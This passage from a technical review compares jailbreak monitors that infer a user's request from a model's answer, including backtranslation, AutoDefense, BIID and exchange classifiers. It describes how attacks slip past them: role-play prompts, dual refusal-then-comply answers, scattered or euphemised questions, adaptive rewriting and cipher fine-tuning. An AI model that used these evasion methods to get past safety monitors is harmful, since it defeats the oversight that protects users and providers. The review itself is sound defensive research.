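At a threshold of 2, the forward inverter caught more of both harmful sets than the reverse-trained one but flagged 17% of the hard benign questions. Comparing the inverters at the same threshold is misleading if one tends to write more alarming guesses. A fairer comparison uses a threshold of 4 for the reverse-trained inverter and 6 for the forward one, where both flagged few benign questions. At those thresholds, the reverse-trained inverter missed three human-labelled questions and 47 jailbreaks, while the forward one missed five human-labelled questions and 51 jailbreaks. This advantage is slight for a model that takes weeks to train. Reverse training helped most clearly on hard benign questions. The monitor flagged none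 of them at any threshold when it used the reverse-trained inverter. Alarming words in an answer seem to mislead this inverter less about what the user asked.

After Yerram and colleagues also fine-tuned both inverters on question-and-answer tasks, the inverters missed more jailbreaks at every threshold. The researchers don't explain why, but a possible reason is that the fine-tuning data contained mostly harmless questions, which would make the inverters less likely to guess harmful ones.

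### An open reverse-trained model

A developer who wants a reverse-trained inverter no longer has to pre-train one. In *LEDOM*, Yin, Cheng and colleagues (2025) released reverse-trained models with two billion and seven billion parameters, trained on 435 billion tokens of general text, mathematics and code. They also trained forward models of the same design on the same data, so the two kinds of model differ only in the direction in which they process text.

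LEDOM can write plausible questions from answers. Given a calculation that someone eats three eggs a day and so 21 in a week, it wrote a word problem with the right arithmetic, but about a cat that loves eggs, which the calculation hadn't mentioned.

Yin and colleagues give a reason why inferring a request from an answer should be easier than predicting the answer from the request. Let X be the request and Y the answer, and let H be entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The total uncertainty about the pair is the same whichever comes first:

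H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y)

Rearranging gives H(Y | X) − H(X | Y) = H(Y) − H(X). Answers are usually longer and more varied than requests, so the right-hand side is positive. This means that knowing the answer leaves less uncertainty about the request than knowing the request leaves about the answer. The comparison is only relative, so a great deal of uncertainty about the request can remain.

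Reverse training also made LEDOM learn more slowly than its forward twin and end with a higher training loss, because in ordinary language a word is usually easier to predict from the words before it than from the words after it. The seven-billion-parameter version scored 39% on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, while its twin scored 57%. Answering questions is the opposite of an inverter's job, so these scores may understate how useful LEDOM would be in a monitor. Even so, an inverter that knows little chemistry will have trouble inferring which compound a user wanted to make.

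In another experiment, Yin and colleagues used a LEDOM model fine-tuned on mathematics to choose between answers. An ordinary model wrote 64 answers to each problem, and LEDOM computed how probable the problem was given each answer. Combining this score with the ordinary model's probabilities raised one model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition from 16.7% to 23.3%, or two more problems out of thirty. LEDOM's score therefore contains some information about whether an answer fits a question. A monitor could use it to discard guessed requests that don't fit the answer, as the backtranslation defence does with the target model's probabilities. However, they did not test LEDOM on misuse.

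LEDOM has had no safety training. Given the sentence "Congratulations! Now you have learned how to make drugs", it wrote detailed instructions that might have come before it. This lack of training is partly an advantage for an inverter, which won't refuse to name a harmful request, but a provider would have to keep the inverter's guesses away from users.

### Separate roles for inferring and judging

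Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDefense*, divided the work among several agents, each of which is a language model with its own instructions. In the full version, an answer passes through these steps:

1. An input agent places the answer in a template with OpenAI's usage rules.
2. An intention analyser describes what the text is meant to do.
3. A prompt analyser uses that description to write three prompts that could have produced the answer.
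4. A judge reads the answer and both analyses, then rules the answer valid or invalid.
5. An output agent either releases the answer or replaces it with a fixed refusal.

A coordinator passes messages between the analysers and the judge. Zeng and colleagues kept the user's prompt from all the agents because a jailbreak in it could trick them too. The judge does see the answer, so a bad guess at the prompt doesn't decide the outcome on its own, as it can in the backtranslation defence.

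Each agent's instructions include an example in which the answer lists the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The three inferred prompts are about removing street signs, cutting metal, and dismantling a sign for an art project. The example judgement calls the answer invalid whatever the context. The judge's only example therefore shows that an innocent explanation doesn't excuse the answer, so the three guesses don't work as a vote. This probably has a similar effect to telling the inverter to look for the most harmful request.

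Zeng and colleagues tested the system on GPT-3.5's answers to 390 harmful questions, collecting five answers to each. They added instructions telling GPT-3.5 not to use words such as "cannot" and to begin with "Certainly! Here is". When every agent ran on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the attack success rate fell from 55.74% to 7.95%, and a single model that performed all the steps in one prompt did nearly as well. The full system also blocked 6.76% of the answers to 1,000 ordinary instructions.

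Attack success fell similarly on other targets, from 41% to 10% on Mixtral under the same attack and from 65% to 5% on Vicuna-13B under AIM, a role-play prompt that had circulated online. But in all these tests the harmful answers were readable English, and most of them probably began with the same forced phrase.

The model that plays the agents matters a great deal. These are the results for GPT-3.5 as the target, with three agents:

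| Model in the agents' roles | Attack success rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.13% | 37.32% |
| Llama 2 70B | 6.05% | 13.12% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.95% | 6.76% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 12.77% | 0.44% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13.95% | 0.96% |
| Vicuna 13B | 26.15% | 0.38% |

Much of the difference between the models is in how readily they object. Each model in the table lets through more attacks than the one above it, and nearly every one blocks fewer ordinary answers. Mixtral did slightly better than GPT-3.5 on both measures, but no model did best on both. Model size doesn't reliably predict performance, since the 70B Llama 2 blocked nearly twice as many ordinary answers as the 13B version.

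In one published example, a lenient model inferred the wrong request. A user had asked GPT-3.5 for jokes about a friend's boyfriend, who uses a wheelchair and is Muslim, and it had supplied them. When Llama 2 served as both prompt analyser and judge, it inferred a request for a joke about someone in a wheelchair and blocked the answer. When Vicuna served in both roles, it inferred requests for a "clean and harmless joke" that obeyed the law and respected people's privacy, and it let the answer through. Those conditions weren't in the answer but resemble the usage rules in the template, so Vicuna seems to have copied its instructions into its guesses. A developer can reduce this risk by giving the rules only to the judge.

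A very cautious model can also fail at inversion by refusing to guess. In another example, Llama 2 was given instructions for creating a fake identity and refused to infer any prompts, on the grounds that doing so might promote illegal activity. The judge still blocked the answer, so the system worked without an inferred request. Its success rate therefore doesn't show how often the guesses were right or whether the judge needed them. An inverter without safety training, such as LEDOM, would at least not refuse.

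### Adding Llama Guard to the agents

With the 7B Llama 2, the system blocked too many ordinary answers, so Zeng and colleagues added a fourth agent that runs Llama Guard, Meta's exchange classifier, which works best when given both the prompt and the answer. Because the system withholds the real prompt, the agent pairs the answer with each inferred prompt. If Llama Guard finds none of the pairs unsafe, the agent reports that the answer is safe, and the judge weighs this report along with the other analyses.

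The false positive rate fell from 37.32% to 6.80%, while the attack success rate rose from 3.13% to 11.08%. The system blocked about 305 fewer of every 1,000 ordinary answers but let through about 80 more of every 1,000 attacks. That would be a good trade for most services, because ordinary requests far outnumber attacks.

However, the 13B Llama 2 without Llama Guard had almost the same false positive rate, 6.76%, and a lower attack success rate, 7.95%, so a provider able to run the larger model would do better to use it. The Llama Guard variant is more useful as evidence that an exchange classifier can work with inferred prompts, which would suit a monitor that never receives the real ones.

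With the 13B model, the three agents took an average of 6.95 seconds per answer on one high-end processor.

### A retest with two more attacks

*Evaluating Multi-Agent Defences Against Jailbreaking Attacks on Large Language Models* (Wit and Pang, 2025) repeated the AutoDefense experiment and added two jailbreak prompts from a public website. It used GPT-3.5 as both the target model and the agents, and the more capable GPT-4.1 to judge which answers were actually harmful.

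They call ethical answers "positive", the reverse of the usual convention, so their "false positive" is a harmful answer that the monitor lets through, and their "false negative" is a harmless answer that it blocks. The abstract says that multi-agent systems improve resistance to jailbreaks, "especially by reducing false negatives". The systems with more agents did block fewer harmless answers, but they also let more harmful ones through. The table follows the usual convention.

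| Attack | Agents | Harmful answers let through | Harmless answers blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original AutoDefense attack | 1 | 5 of 190 (3%) | 27 of 200 (14%) |
| | 2 | 36 of 190 (19%) | 7 of 200 (4%) |
| | 3 | 41 of 190 (22%) | 2 of 200 (1%) |
| BetterDan | 1 | 5 of 116 (4%) | 200 of 274 (73%) |
| | 2 | 29 of 116 (25%) | 26 of 274 (9%) |
| | 3 | 31 of 116 (27%) | 3 of 274 (1%) |
| JB | 1 | 6 of 215 (3%) | 110 of 175 (63%) |
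| | 2 | 82 of 215 (38%) | 40 of 175 (23%) |
| | 3 | 139 of 215 (65%) | 19 of 175 (11%) |

The systems differed in their tasks as well as their number of agents. The single agent only had to say whether the text was suitable to show a user, whereas the larger systems also analysed its intention and inferred the prompts behind it. Those extra steps seem to have made GPT-3.5 more lenient. For instance, when one answer listed programming languages that are common in malware, the three-agent judge called its intention "educational and informative". Inferring the request can thus produce an innocent explanation as easily as a harmful one, and nothing in the answer rules out the innocent one.

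The JB prompt was especially effective because it made the target model answer twice, first as itself and then as an unrestricted character. Many answers therefore opened with a refusal and continued with the forbidden material. In two cases that Wit and Pang examined, the two-agent system accepted such an answer because it began with a refusal.

Some of the 139 apparent misses are debatable. One answer on counterfeiting said only that it takes printing presses, special inks and suitable paper, and repeated that it is a crime. GPT-4.1 also made mistakes in the other direction, such as counting a list of pornography websites as harmless. The share of harmless answers blocked isn't comparable with the false positive rates of Zeng and colleagues, because these answers responded to jailbreak attempts rather than ordinary users' requests.

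The retest results for the original attack were broadly similar to those of the first study. With three agents, 10.5% of all attempts still succeeded, compared with 13.95% when Zeng and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the agents. For the JB attack, 36% succeeded, down from 55% without a defence. A low attack success rate on one jailbreak prompt is therefore weak evidence of a low rate on another, even when the monitor never sees the prompt.

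### Inferring intent from both the prompt and the answer

All the monitors described so far in this section infer the request only from the answer. Tong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Intention Inference Enhances LLMs' Defense Against Multi-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, use the prompt as well. Their system, BIID, has two stages:

1. Before the target model answers, a language model reads the user's latest message, states the underlying intent and decides whether to refuse.
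2. If the message passes, the target model answers. The language model then reads the answer alone, infers the intent behind it and again decides whether to refuse.

Like *SAID*, BIID's first stage saves computation when it works, but it reads text the attacker wrote. *Reactivating Alignment* (2026) tested an earlier defence that asks a model to identify the intention behind a prompt and found it weak against elaborate jailbreaks such as AutoDAN. In one failure, the prompt told the model to ignore its earlier instructions and play a character in "Developer Mode". BIID's second stage is meant to catch such attacks.

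Tong and colleagues tested ten attacks on two Llama models, using requests from two collections. The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B on 200 HarmBench requests and the stage that contributed most, according to their analysis.

| Attack | How it works | No defence | BIID | Where BIID mostly stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandomSearch | Appends an optimised string | 84.5% | 0% | Prompt |
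| GCG | Appends an optimised string | 5.5% | 0.5% | Prompt |
| ICA | Shows examples of compliance | 2.5% | 1% | Prompt |
| ActorAttack | Approaches the request over several turns | 37.5% | 0.5% | Prompt |
| AIM | Fixed role-play | 39.5% | 0.5% | Answer |
| BetterDAN | Fixed role-play | 14% | 1% | Answer |
| PAIR | Rewrites the prompt repeatedly | 36% | 3.5% | Often neither |
| Past tense | Asks how people used to do it | 21% | 0.5% | Often neither |
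| Future tense | Asks how people will do it | 5% | 0% | Often neither |
| Crescendo | Escalates over several turns | 22.5% | 1% | Often neither |

Results on the 70B Llama were similar, with no attack succeeding more than 5% of the time. Of three collections of multi-turn conversations, BIID had the largest effect on MHJ, a set of jailbreaks that people wrote by hand. Attack success fell from 58% to 1.4% on the 8B Llama, from 53% to 0.7% on the 8B Qwen3, and from 43% to zero on the 70B Llama. BIID let through less than 2% of the attacks in the other two collections, but few of the attacks in those collections succeeded without a defence, and some simpler defences did as well or better.

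These are much better multi-turn results than the backtranslation defence achieved against CrescendoX, but the attacks were different. The conversations in the three collections are also fixed, so the attacker can't rephrase a message after a refusal. Neither of the two stages, as Tong and colleagues define them, uses the earlier conversation. BIID may do well because it checks every turn, and a multi-turn attack usually has to become explicit at some point. An attacker who kept every message and answer innocuous could still get past both stages.

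The results on role-play attacks are the best evidence that inferring the request from the answer helps. AIM and BetterDAN mostly got past the stage that checks the prompt, but the stage that checks the answer then caught them. Many attempts at the attacks marked "often neither" passed both stages but produced nothing harmful. Tong and colleagues suggest that disguising the request had weakened it. Most of these attempts failed even without a defence.

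However, the breakdown doesn't show what either stage could do alone. The second stage only receives messages that the first has passed, so an attack that both would have caught counts only toward the first. Tong and colleagues compared BIID with seven other defences, but not with backtranslation or AutoDefense, so it is unclear how much the prompt stage adds to a monitor that already infers the request from the answer.

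Tong and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary users only with AlpacaEval, where BIID largely preserved the quality of the model's answers. Few ordinary instructions sound dangerous, so this test can't show how BIID treats the users it is most likely to block by mistake. The team did not use an over-refusal test such as XSTest, which includes 250 safe questions that resemble harmful ones.

Related defences have done badly on over-refusal tests. *SoK* (2026), a survey with its own experiments, found that the earlier defence that infers intention from the prompt raised the over-refusal rate of Llama 3.1 8B from 8.0% to 32.4%. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested a different combination of input and output checks, which raised wrongful refusals of safe XSTest questions from 9.6% to 19.6% on a Qwen model and from 8.0%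 to 25.6% on a Llama model. BIID may do better than either, but it refuses if either stage flags a problem, so the second stage can only add to the false alarms of the first.

### The choices side by side

The table lists the main design choices. Its rows come from different target models, attacks and benign questions, so they can't be used to rank the systems. The most informative comparisons are between settings of the same system.

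| Choice | Tested by | Added cost | Effect on attacks | Effect on benign cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several reverse-trained guesses, threshold 2 | Yerram and colleagues | Weeks of pre-training; several guesses and filter checks per answer | Missed 38 of 72 jailbreaks that had passed the filter | Flagged 0% of hard and 8% of easy questions |
| The same, threshold 4 | Yerram and colleagues | The same | Missed 47 of 72 | Flagged 0% and 2% |
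| Ready-made reverse-trained model | Yin and colleagues | No pre-training, but weak factual knowledge | Not tested | Not tested |
| Three agents, Llama 2 13B | Zeng and colleagues | 6.95 seconds per answer | Success fell from 55.74% to 7.95% | Blocked 6.76% |
| Three agents, Llama 2 7B | Zeng and colleagues | A smaller model, time not reported | Success fell to 3.13% | Blocked 37.32% |
| The same, with Llama Guard | Zeng and colleagues | One classifier check per inferred prompt | Success fell to 11.08% | Blocked 6.80% |
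| Three agents, GPT-3.5, three attacks | Wit and Pang | About 2 seconds per answer | Let through 22%, 27% and 65% of harmful answers | Blocked 1%, 1% and 11% of harmless answers to jailbreak attempts |
| Intent from the prompt, then from the answer | Tong and colleagues | One check before the answer and one after | Success of 5% or less for all ten attacks on two Llama models | Quality largely preserved on ordinary instructions; no over-refusal test |

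## Whether an inferred request adds anything to an ordinary classifier

Most tests of inversion monitors compare them with no defence or with defences that alter the prompt. Someone choosing a monitor also needs to know whether inferring the request improves on an ordinary classifier, which judges the answer directly, with or without the prompt.

An inverter sees only the answer, so its guess can't contain any evidence about the user that the answer lacks. Let H stand for whether the user asked for something harmful, O for the answer and S′ for the inferred request. Then

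P(H | O, S′) = P(H | O)

A judge that made perfect use of the answer would gain nothing from also reading the inferred request (an instance of the data-processing inequality). The real prompt S, however, can contain facts that are missing from the answer, such as the whittler's plan to kill their sister, so P(H | O, S) can differ from P(H | O).

A judge that fails to recognise a long answer as harmful may still recognise a one-line request as harmful. Inferring the request should therefore help weaker judges more.

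### Having the model rate its own answer

Wang and colleagues compared the backtranslation defence with a simpler check, in which the target model rates the harmfulness of its own answer from 1 to 10 without seeing the prompt. For GPT-3.5-turbo, the system refused the user at a rating of 5 or more. Llama 2 and Vicuna rated most benign cases as unethical or illegal, so for those models the system refused only at a rating of 10. The table gives defence success rates, with self-rating first and backtranslation second.

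| Attack | GPT-3.5-turbo | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 94% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 30% / 98% |
| PAIR | 66% / 88% | 82% / 98% | 32% / 94% |
| AutoDAN | 96% / 98% | 100% / 98% | 12% / 96% |
| PAP | 30% / 70% | – | – |

The small gap between the two methods on GPT-3.5-turbo under GCG is misleading, because the model resisted 94% of attacks even without a defence. That left only three attacks to stop, and self-rating brought no improvement. PAIR is a better test because its attacks succeeded 64% of the time against the undefended model. Self-rating cut this to 34% and backtranslation to 12%. Average answer quality for ordinary users was nearly the same under the two defences, at 8.58 and 8.60 out of 10. This is good evidence that inferring the request can help a model that rates answers tolerably well, at least by 2023 standards.

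The much larger gaps on Vicuna are harder to interpret, because part of the difference probably comes from how readily each defence refused requests. With its cut-off at 10, self-rating lowered the quality of ordinary answers only from 6.80 to 6.74, while backtranslation lowered it to 6.34. With a lower cut-off, self-rating would have stopped more attacks but also refused more ordinary users.

Backtranslation also replaces both the answer with an inferred request and the rating with a refusal test. Vicuna may simply be better at refusing than at rating. A fairer test of the inference step would have Vicuna rate the inferred requests too. In AutoDefense, by Zeng and colleagues, Vicuna-13B inferred the prompts and then judged the answer, and 26% of attacks still succeeded. This suggests that the refusal test may matter, but AutoDefense used a different attack and a different target model.

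Although a rating is only a number, self-rating was also slower on Vicuna, taking 65.84 seconds per ordinary prompt compared with 49.86 for backtranslation with early stopping.

### One agent or three

Zeng and colleagues ran several monitors against the same attack on GPT-3.5:

| Monitor | What it reads | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.74% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | Answer | 53.79% |
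| Self Defense, a plain check by a language model | Answer | 43.64% |
| Llama Guard | Answer | 29.44% |
| Llama Guard | Prompt and answer | 21.28% |
| AutoDefense, one agent | Answer | 9.44% |
| AutoDefense, three agents | Answer | 7.95% |

The single agent follows all of AutoDefense's steps in one prompt. Zeng and colleagues credit this procedure for the agent's large lead over Self Defense, in which the model only gives a verdict. They may be right, but the single agent also receives OpenAI's usage rules and a worked example in which the verdict is "invalid". It blocked 9.24% of ordinary answers, so some of its lead may come from blocking more answers of every kind. Every version of AutoDefense infers the prompts, so we can't tell how much that step contributes by comparing the versions.

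Comparing one agent with three does show whether it helps to divide the work. Zeng and colleagues tried nine models in the agents' roles, including these seven:

| Model in the agents' roles | Attack success, one agent | Attack success, three agents | False positives, one agent | False positives, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10.87% | 3.13% | 17.16% | 37.32% |
| Llama 2 13B | 9.44% | 7.95% | 9.24% | 6.76% |
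| Llama 2 70B | 11.69% | 6.05% | 3.00% | 13.12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.44% | 13.95% | 4.44% | 0.96% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11.59% | 12.77% | 2.22% | 0.44% |
| Vicuna 7B | 13.33% | 22.31% | 37.84% | 2.40% |
| Vicuna 33B | 28.31% | 23.59% | 2.40% | 1.64% |

Only Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 33B improved on both measures with three agents. With the other models, dividing the work mostly reduced one kind of error and increased the other, and which one fell depended on the model. Llama 2 70B stopped more attacks but blocked over four times as many ordinary answers, while GPT-3.5 let through nearly twice as many attacks but blocked far fewer ordinary answers. A developer could probably get much of the same effect by moving a threshold.

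With Llama 2 13B, one agent took 2.81 seconds per answer and three took 6.95. Zeng and colleagues say the single agent looks faster because a model working alone tends to skip reasoning steps. Its attack success rate was still within 1.5 percentage points of the three-agent rate, so skipping steps seems to have made little difference to catching attacks.

### What the real prompt adds

AutoDefense may miss some attacks because it hides the prompt from its agents. Llama Guard stopped 47% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded when it was given only the answer, and 62% when it was also given the prompt, even though the prompt contained the jailbreak.

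This attack probably made the prompt unusually informative, because it apparently left the harmful question in plain words. An elaborate role-play would be less informative and more likely to mislead a classifier. The prompt can also distort the verdict on an answer. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces LLaDA-Guard, a classifier that scores how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain a text and chooses the better one. When judging answers, it showed less "prompt leakage" than rival classifiers, which presumably means that an alarming prompt is more likely to sway the rivals' verdicts on a harmless answer.

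AutoDefense still did better without the prompt than Llama Guard did with it. However, the two systems use different models and different amounts of computation, and Llama Guard dates from 2023. A monitor that infers the request needs to beat a strong, recent classifier that reads the whole exchange.

### A modern exchange classifier

Anthropic has published details of such a classifier, which it built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its earlier system had one classifier for the prompt and another that read only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers got past both. Some scattered a harmful question across the functions of a computer program and had the model put it back together. Others had the model replace sensitive terms with innocent ones, such as calling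 chemical reagents "food flavorings".

An exchange classifier has an advantage in both cases. The scattered question often becomes recognisable once the model starts to reassemble it in the answer, and the prompt can explain what the substituted words mean. An inverter would have trouble with the flavourings, because the answer alone most naturally suggests a request about food.

The exchange classifier first judges the prompt alone. As the target model writes its answer, the classifier judges each batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation. It can reuse its computation on the prompt, which keeps the compute needed for the repeated checks manageable. Because the checks run during writing, the provider doesn't have to withhold the answer until it is complete, as it would with the backtranslation defence.

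Cunningham and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on synthetic examples to make the classifier. They didn't need to train it specifically to judge exchanges, since a classifier trained on prompts already worked well. They set its threshold so that it refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between users and chatbots. Zeng and colleagues reached a false positive rate of 0.38% at best with three agents, on a different set of ordinary requests and with a model that let through 26% of attacks.

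To test robustness, they paid people to look for jailbreaks that would work on eight questions about these weapons. They counted a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions. A jailbreak worked on a question if the answer met at least half as many of the grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Attackers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
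|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |

The rate fell by about half, but two vulnerabilities are very few to judge by. If both systems had the same underlying rate and each discovery were independent, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer of the fifteen vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. The time attackers needed is some further evidence. Four attacks on the earlier system got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did so, and it took 100 hours.

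The exchange classifier also judged answers with a larger model than the earlier system used, so it took about 50% more compute to run. It guarded Claude Opus 4, while the earlier system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect that difference to matter much, but the larger classifier could account for some of the improvement.

They then reduced the compute needed by using a smaller exchange classifier that screens all traffic and passes about 10% of it to a more accurate one. Attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries to this system, again about 0.9 per 100,000, though the questions and bounties were different. A final version, which also used the target model's activations, flagged only 0.05% of real traffic.

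None of these systems writes down an inferred request, and Cunningham and colleagues didn't test adding one, so their results can't show whether it would help. The results do set a demanding standard, because an extra step would have to catch attacks that a trained classifier misses without raising a false positive rate that is already 0.1% or less.

### Classifiers trained to state the intent

Other researchers have trained classifiers to state the user's intent before giving a verdict. Most of these classifiers read the prompt, so they don't perform inversion, but they test the related idea that a judge does better if it first puts the request into words. They are usually scored by F1, but not the token F1 used for inverters. Here precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags. F1 is again their harmonic mean,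 from 0 to 1.

For *Paved with True Intents*, six students annotated 1,275 difficult prompts, describing in one sentence what the user wanted and marking the prompt as harmful or safe. The researchers then fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The version trained to give only the label had an F1 of 0.668, and the version trained to write the intent before the label had an F1 of 0.750. This is the largest gain in any comparison that isolates the intent step. The researchers chose each version's learning rate using the same two datasets it was scored on, so both scores may be somewhat inflated.

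Without the training, asking for the intent helped much less, raising the original Llama model's F1 from 0.631 to 0.670. When the researchers also told the model to reason step by step, asking for the intent lowered the score from 0.687 to 0.669. A developer who just adds "first state what the user wants" to a judge's instructions is therefore unlikely to get the gain that training produced.

The errors suggest that this is because the model, even after training, often treated the prompt's cover story as the user's intent and so labelled a harmful request as safe. Inferring the request from the answer might avoid this error, but the study covers only prompts.

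The researchers also trained a model by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct labels. Also rewarding accurate descriptions of the intent raised its average F1 on five benchmarks from 0.818 to 0.836. Both versions wrote down an intent, so the difference measures the value of getting it right. In another experiment, with everything else held fixed, replacing the original dataset's harm labels with the students' labels raised F1 from 0.800 to 0.811. Adding the students' descriptions of intent raised it by about the same amount, to 0.822.

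With far more data, the intent step has shown almost no benefit. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter classifier on about 812,000 examples, with and without an intent label. The label raised average F1 from 0.855 to 0.863 on prompts and from 0.847 to 0.848 on answers. The finished classifier scored 0.886 and 0.870, but most of its gain over the version without the label came from extra training on cases it had got wrong.

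A classifier trained on a large dataset may already have learned what a written intent would add. But the intent label in DT-Guard is also much less informative than a sentence. It has three values: normal, risky, and attack. "Normal" means a benign request or a safe answer, so the label largely repeats the classifier's verdict. The result is therefore weak evidence against writing out the request in full.

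*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-Guard, which compares two readings of each prompt. Its teacher, an earlier model called ARBITER, writes the strongest innocent interpretation, then the strongest harmful one, then a comparison of the two. Including the innocent reading addresses a weakness of asking an inverter only for the most harmful request. LR-Guard learns to do the same in 32 internal slots instead of in text, which cuts the time per prompt from 9.8 seconds to 0.5.

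Islam and colleagues don't report results for a version without the two readings, so the gain from that step is unknown. The nearest comparison is with classifiers trained on the same data that give a verdict without reasoning. When tested on prompts from the dataset used in training, LR-Guard scored 0.880 against 0.875 for the best such classifier on one dataset, 0.837 against 0.822 on another, and the same 0.889 on the third. On unfamiliar datasets it was ahead in all six comparisons, but by less than 0.01 in four. In the other two it led by 0.06 to 0.08, but it was compared there only with a family of lightweight classifiers, so model size may explain those leads.

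*Verifying Intent and Harm* (Thota, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to whole exchanges. One agent assesses the intent of the prompt, another assesses the harm in the answer, and each then revises its assessment after receiving the other's. A judge makes the final decision, and all three have access to both the prompt and the answer. The system is meant for cases where either the prompt or the answer is misleading. For example, a request for a phishing email "for staff training" may produce a usable phishing email, or an alarming answer may be only a summary of a text that the user supplied.

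On Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a current model, the full system raised average F1 from 0.872 to 0.953 compared with a single agent that reasons step by step. It also cut the false positive rate on benign but sensitive requests from 11.6% to 6.2%. These are large gains, but the full system also has a second round of discussion and a separate judge, so this comparison doesn't show how much the intent analysis contributed. The intent agent also classifies the type of task and looks for signs of manipulation by reading the real prompt, whereas an inverter infers the prompt from the output.

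The benchmarks may understate the value of understanding the request. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found in *Intent Laundering* that widely used safety datasets rely too heavily on words with obvious negative connotations, which real attackers would avoid. A classifier can score well on such data by reacting to those words, without working out what the user wants. Stating the inferred intent might help more against carefully worded attacks, but only if the inference is correct.

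### Where an inferred request is worth its cost

Measurements suggest that backtranslation helps when the judge is weak. It clearly beat self-rating on Vicuna and, under the PAIR and PAP attacks, on GPT-3.5-turbo. A small operator that runs an old or lightly trained model might see a similar benefit. But the measurements come from 2023 models, and such an operator could also download a trained exchange classifier. Backtranslation would have to beat that classifier too, and Wang and colleagues didn't include one in their comparison.

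When outputs arrive without their prompts, the case for inferring a prompt rests mostly on argument, not experiment. An investigator or a spam filter can't use the real prompt, and an exchange classifier that expects a prompt may work better with a guess than with nothing. Zeng and colleagues gave inferred prompts to Llama Guard, but only as one of four agents. A useful experiment would be to run Llama Guard alone on the answer and an inferred prompt. An attack success rate near 21% would mean the guess made up for most of what was lost by hiding the prompt, while a rate near 29% would mean it added little.

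An inferred request could give human reviewers an explanation that is quick to read, and a provider would need to generate one only for flagged cases. LR-Guard can turn its internal reasoning back into text on demand, which brings the time per prompt to 2.8 seconds. An annotator checked 100 reconstructions and found that 72 preserved the meaning of all three parts of the teacher's reasoning. In 15 of the 100, the reconstructed comparison contradicted LR-Guard's own verdict, so a reviewer would have read an argument for the wrong decision. Islam and colleagues didn't test whether the explanations helped reviewers decide faster or more accurately.

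A provider that has the prompts and a good exchange classifier has the least reason to add an inverter. It could test whether one would help by running the same judge on its own traffic twice, once with only the prompt and answer and once with the inferred request as well. Each version's threshold would be set so that both flag the same share of benign exchanges. The inferred request would be worth adding only if the judge caught more attacks with it than without it.

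## How the monitor fails against a deliberate attacker

Inferring the request from the answer assumes that attackers control only the prompt, but they can also partly control the answer by using the prompt to tell the model how to write it. The disguised prompt in the charity example dictated the model's opening words, and in another test a stray word in the prompt moved the theft to a website. These prompts did little to mislead the inverter, but they weren't designed to.

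The answer must remain useful to the attacker, which limits how they can alter it. But it doesn't have to be useful to anyone else, and the attacker may have information the inverter lacks, such as a code set up in the prompt or the answers another account received. Inference fails when the attacker can get something harmful out of the answers that the inverter can't detect.

### The one adaptive test of backtranslation

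In the backtranslation results so far, attackers prepared their prompts against an undefended model. Wang and colleagues also let one attack, PAIR, query the defended system and revise its prompts after each failure. PAIR ran 20 parallel conversations of up to three rounds each, so it had up to 60 tries per request. The table shows defence success rates.

| Target model | Backtranslation, no access to the defence | Backtranslation, with access | Best rival defence, with access |
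|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 88% | 76% | 64% (paraphrasing) |
| Llama 2 13B | 98% | 94% | 82% (SmoothLLM) |
| Vicuna-13B | 94% | 56% | 6% (self-rating) |

On Vicuna, successful attacks rose from 3 in 50 to 22 in 50. Backtranslation still did far better than the other defences, which all did slightly worse on Vicuna than no defence. Backtranslation used the same inverter for all three target models, so the differences in its results must come from the target models. Wang and colleagues point to Vicuna's weak safety training, which would make it more likely to accept an inferred request that sounds only mildly harmful.

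These figures probably overstate how well the defence would work today, because the model that rewrote the prompts for PAIR was also Vicuna-13B, and a current model would write better ones.

Wang and colleagues did not run GCG or AutoDAN against the defended system. Both attacks need the probability of a chosen output, which is hard to define for a system with several stages. For PAP, they had only prompts that other researchers had released. The high scores against these attacks therefore measure how well backtranslation handles prompts written for a different system. They also did not test ciphers.

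### Encoded or disguised answers

An inverter can't infer a request from an answer it can't read. The best measurements of this problem come from fine-tuning services, where customers can use their own training data to teach a model a code, then exchange harmful messages in it. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tested monitors on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way. Some of the codes produced obvious gibberish, while others hid the message in lines of ordinary-looking text. The table shows how many harmful encoded cases each monitor caught.

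| Monitor | Letter substitution, new key | Unfamiliar cipher family | Hidden in text, first scheme | Hidden in text, second scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Separate Claude model, told to look for ciphers | 100% | 100% | 46% | 81% |
| The fine-tuned model, judging its own input | 99.7% | 99.7% | 87% | 89% |
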